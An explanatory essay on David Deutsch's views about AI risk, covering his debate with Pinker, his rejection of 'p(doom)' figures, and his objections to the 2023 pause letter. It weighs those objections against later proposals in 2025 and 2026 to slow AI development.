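Pinker would avoid the problem by building tools instead of people. He also doubted that anyone could know whether an AGI felt anything, and an AGI without feelings might not be someone who could be enslaved. Deutsch answered with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. The computation stays the same, so if experience disappeared, it must have been something additional to the computation. Deutsch considers that dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the physical world. Pinker said that experience might depend on what brains are made of, which would still be physical. Neither could suggest a test, and Pinker expected people to be having the same debate in 100 years.

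### Why he rejects probabilities of doom

People who worry about AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe. Shapira puts his at about 50 per cent by 2050. Deutsch argues, using Popper's reasoning, that such numbers are meaningless because what happens will depend on discoveries that people, and perhaps AGIs, have not made yet. Nobody can predict the content of a discovery without already having made it, so a forecast that depends on future discoveries is prophecy.

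When Walker raised the subject, Deutsch added that asking for the probability of doom is a trap. Answering zero or one breaks the rules of Bayesian reasoning, because no evidence could then change your mind. If you say one in a million, the other person says that is far too high for the end of the human race. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so if the loss is infinite, the expected loss is infinite too, however small the probability. You must then do whatever the other person says, no matter what you have to sacrifice.

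This is a good objection to treating extinction as an infinite loss, but people can also use a probability with a finite loss. If the loss is eight billion lives, a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which a government could weigh against the lives AI might save. The answer then depends on the probability, and Deutsch's more basic complaint is that no one can find out what it is.

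Deutsch does accept probabilities for random processes. A doctor whose area has many Brazilian immigrants can sensibly think that a patient is more likely to have the Zika virus. Pinker wanted to use probabilities more widely. He mentioned a betting market on whether the president of Harvard would have to resign by the end of the year, and research by Philip Tetlock in which people who put numbers on their forecasts regularly beat newspaper pundits. Deutsch said that such markets reward people for knowing something others don't, just as he was rewarded for buying Apple shares when everyone else expected the company to fail. Tetlock's forecasters often started from how frequently similar events had happened before, and there is no such record for the first AGI, so Deutsch has good grounds for distrusting a figure like 50 per cent.

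But if nobody can predict new knowledge, nobody can know that we will create the knowledge we need in time. Deutsch accepts this about progress in general. He told Patel that unlimited horizons don't guarantee that we will get anywhere, or that we won't start declining tomorrow. He is more confident about AI. He told Pinker that the fear of doom was a passing fad, and guessed that AGI was still a very long way off, which is also a forecast about knowledge nobody has yet created.

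Shapira tried to test this in May 2026, after OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. In a livestream on 22 May, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira said he had tagged Deutsch on X to ask whether this was new knowledge. Deutsch had not answered him, but had commented "Amazing" under a post about the result by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Someone else had asked Deutsch whether the result changed his philosophical view of AI models. His comment doesn't answer that question, and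 his guess about AGI depends a good deal on the answer.

### Two writers who changed their minds

Deutsch's arguments have persuaded some people who used to expect doom. One of them wrote on a forum that he had considered AI humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, until Deutsch's work on universality and creativity changed his mind. He argued that a mind able to master physics could also see why murder is wrong. A reader who agreed with most of the post objected to its suggestion that people who call for regulation are cynical, and the writer withdrew the suggestion. Other readers complained that he had used an LLM to help write the post.

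In 2025, Deep Dish announced that its writer's p(doom) had "dropped off a cliff". The writer had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016, but had come to think that AGI was not close, that superintelligence was an incoherent idea and that the orthogonality thesis was probably wrong.

Hundreds of people responded, and the best replies were about how an AGI differs from a dangerous human. One reader, Jacob, pointed out that serial killers think at human speed and that the police can lock them up. The writer admitted he had no proof that an AGI would be less dangerous than that comparison implied. He still believed people could understand anything an AGI knew, but he now thought that speed alone might make it a far greater threat than any human child. He also decided that caution was reasonable "this one time", although he knew Deutsch dislikes the precautionary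 principle. He hoped for very capable AI tools and, at least for now, no AGI, and said he was probably slightly closer to the doomers than before he replied to the comments.

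## Why does he oppose pausing or restricting AI?

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work. Deutsch declined to sign it and explained why in a short thread on X. He thought a pause would help the wrong people and lead to deaths, and that the same problems would remain when it ended.

### The letter he wouldn't sign

A fuller copy of the "Not signing" thread includes the words missing from upcarta's, but Deutsch doesn't name the letter in it. He almost certainly meant the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which proposed a six-month pause and invited signatures. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March, but the press began covering it a week later. Kahn's *Fortune* report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), appeared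 on the day of Deutsch's thread.

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Researchers would use the pause to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and other work on AI could continue. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Häggström, who had called Deutsch confused about AI risk.

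The surviving copies of the thread include no replies. Two days later, though, the Future of Life Institute answered several of the same objections from other critics in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

### Confidence and prophecy

Deutsch said the letter read to him like "we shouldn't make anything whose effects we can't prophesy". He was exaggerating, but the signatories did write that people should develop powerful AI systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Nobody could have had that confidence about printing or the internet, so the same rule would have stopped both.

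The rule applied only to powerful AI systems, however, and the new protocols had to ensure that a system was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meeting that standard doesn't require anyone to foresee all of a technology's effects. An aviation regulator can find out how much load a wing will bear without knowing what cheap flights will do to a country's economy. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the letter, pointed out in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that society already regulates chemicals, aviation, drugs and cars, and he thought computers deserved similar treatment.

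Engineers know how wings break, though. The signatories complained that not even the makers of the new systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. If that was true, nobody in 2023 knew how to show that such a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and the pause might have continued indefinitely. The case for a pause depends largely on whether researchers can learn to make these systems safe without building them.

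### Would rivals catch up?

Deutsch also thought a pause would give "the world's totalitarian governments and organised criminals a chance to catch up". That wouldn't happen if every key actor stopped, as the signatories wanted, but they didn't explain how to make a hostile government stop.

The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument holds only for a six-month pause. The signatories had asked for "at least" six months, and the institute accepted that the new safeguards would take longer to arrange. If the pause lasted until the safeguards were ready, rivals would also have more time to catch up. Deutsch's point is less convincing for criminals, who can use models that others have trained and might gain more from a powerful new release than from a pause.

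Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign, but he did so because the letter asked for too little. On the day of Deutsch's thread, he wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the world needed an indefinite one with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, countries would track all sales of GPUs, the chips that AI companies use for training, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the limit over time. They would also have to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war.

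This would deal with the rivals Deutsch was worried about, but it has enormous drawbacks, and Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt it. So Deutsch's objection is strongest against a weakly enforced pause, which is the kind people might have agreed to in 2023.

### Did the letter confuse AI with AGI?

Deutsch added in passing that the letter "implicitly confuses AI with AGI". He has a point about the wording. The signatories began with systems like GPT-4, soon asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and later called for AI systems that were more "loyal". By Deutsch's definitions, AI is a tool and so can't be loyal, and nobody should require loyalty of an AGI, which is a mind.

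But several of the dangers in the letter, such as propaganda and the loss of jobs, don't require an AGI. Bengio thought the likely danger was people using the tools with bad intentions or no idea of the consequences. The institute cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model meant for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons.

The distinction also prevents Deutsch from objecting that a pause would wrong the AIs themselves. If GPT-4's successors are not people, delaying their training does not enslave or silence anyone. His case against the pause therefore has to be that it would harm human beings.

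### The cost of waiting

Deutsch expected AI to bring problems, but saw no reason why we wouldn't still face them after a six-month pause, "only worse". He didn't explain why, but he may have meant that rivals would be closer by then, or that we would have missed six months of experience with better models. The signatories hoped that safety research during the pause would leave everyone better prepared. Yudkowsky agreed with Deutsch that six months wouldn't be enough, but concluded that the pause should be longer, because he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

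The Guardian (2023) reported in September that the companies had not paused, so nobody found out who was right about the six-month pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies and said he hadn't expected the letter to stop them.

Deutsch next argued that people would lose six months of benefits, including, "down the line", lives that AI would have saved. Suppose that AI will one day prevent a million deaths a year. If a six-month pause delayed that by six months, 500,000 more people would die. People could keep using existing systems during the pause, but that wouldn't prevent those deaths, because the lives Deutsch had in mind depend on later systems.

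The world has about eight billion people, 16,000 times as many as would die because of the pause in this example. So if the pause reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 16,000, it would save more lives on average than it lost. Deutsch would reject this calculation because he thinks the probability of doom is meaningless. But he also wrote that nobody can know whether AI's effect will be as profound as many expect. If neither the risk of doom nor the benefit of AI can be known, the lives lost to a pause can't settle the matter, and he needs another reason to oppose one.

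Deutsch had argued in his interview with Patel the year before that knowledge has made people much safer. For most of our history, he said, a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped us out, but now it would just mean "higher taxation". Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from a jar that contains a black one, which destroys whoever draws it. Deutsch objected that every white ball we draw leaves fewer black ones in the jar, presumably because what we learn helps us deal with other dangers. He admitted that the next ball could still be black.

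Patel had raised Tyler Cowen's objection that destroying things is much cheaper than building them, and asked Deutsch what would happen when a new bomb cost $60,000. Deutsch thought we were handling threats from "the bad guys" largely wrongly, but not so wrongly as to endanger our existence. His answer leaves open what to do if bombs keep getting cheaper. The asteroid example doesn't help much either, because nobody had to build asteroids to learn how to deflect them.

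### Darwin and dangerous research

Deutsch ended the thread with Charles Darwin, who worked out natural selection about twenty years before he published it. Deutsch thought Darwin was right that the theory's effects would be profound and unpredictable and might even endanger civilisation, but "wrong to delay its publication." Historians disagree about whether fear of these effects made Darwin delay.

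A published theory is open to anyone's criticism, which for a follower of Popper is the best reason to publish. Training a more powerful model inside a company doesn't expose it to criticism in the same way, and the signatories weren't asking anyone to keep a theory secret. Releasing a model also gives people a working machine. Deutsch might say this differs from publishing a theory only in degree, since he told Patel that knowledge can be defined as information with causal power, and a trained model has plenty of that. But so does the genetic code of a deadly virus, and few people would call it a mistake to delay publishing that.

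Research that can itself cause a disaster is a closer comparison. The institute's example was recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They halted some experiments in the 1970s because of possible hazards, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed on rules for continuing them safely. The letter also listed gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it.

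Patel had asked Deutsch whether he would ever say "let's stop" about this kind of research. Deutsch said no, but thought it might be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure before doing the experiments. He compared this to making a laboratory's plastic hoses less permeable before running reagents through them. He saw the security work and the experiments as parts of the same research, and deciding what to discover first as a scheduling problem.

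Patel then asked whether we could forbid the research until the laboratories met a certain standard, and work on safety in the meantime. Deutsch said that would be reasonable "in principle". He added that he didn't know how good the precautions were, and that the most likely leak was an infected worker walking out of the front door. But he was "very suspicious" of making all laboratories stop and meet one criterion. He suspected that stopping wouldn't be necessary and that the criterion would be the wrong one, since the right one depends on the research.

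So Deutsch doesn't reject every restriction on dangerous work. He had also described safety standards for driverless cars as an ordinary matter for politicians and engineers. The 2023 letter asked for something close to what he had conceded to Patel, a delay to certain experiments while people worked out how to do them safely. His suspicion of a single criterion applies to the letter, because the institute suggested drawing the line at the amount of computation used in training, which is at best a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. But that objection is to how the pause would work, and is much narrower than the thread's complaint about prophecy.

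### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute went further in 2025, with a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no open letter on AI safety had attracted a broader group of signatories. The statement largely avoids the confusion that Deutsch complained about, because it does not restrict ordinary AI. But he could hardly accept its terms, because he thinks that superhuman minds are impossible and that controlling a mind is wrong.

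By 2026 some of the people building AI wanted to slow down too. In July, employees of the leading laboratories petitioned for tools to pace AI development deliberately, and Anthropic endorsed the petition (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The same month, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares two of Deutsch's worries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still called for slower progress, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

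On 30 November he announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes him as still believing that a general pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project thought the delay would achieve little by itself. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is small partly because Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data, and continued its other research.

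This estimate is relevant to Deutsch's claim about lost benefits. If useful capabilities are delayed by the same two or three days, the loss will be very small, but so will the time gained. The estimate is much less informative about a six-month pause across the whole industry, which would stop far more work.

His claim about rivals looks stronger than it did in 2023. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-month pause that China ignored could therefore use up at least half of that lead. But Anthropic meant to spend part of its six-week pretraining pause protecting its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could catch up overnight, so a short pause might keep some rivals further behind.

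Lifland and his colleagues would go much further than Amodei. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. They take Deutsch's worry about totalitarian governments seriously, but treat it as a reason to negotiate first.

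Deutsch has no known posts about the 2026 proposals. His answers to Patel suggest he might object less to Anthropic's delay than to the 2023 letter, because a company that puts safety work first is choosing its own schedule, and nobody is forcing every laboratory to stop.
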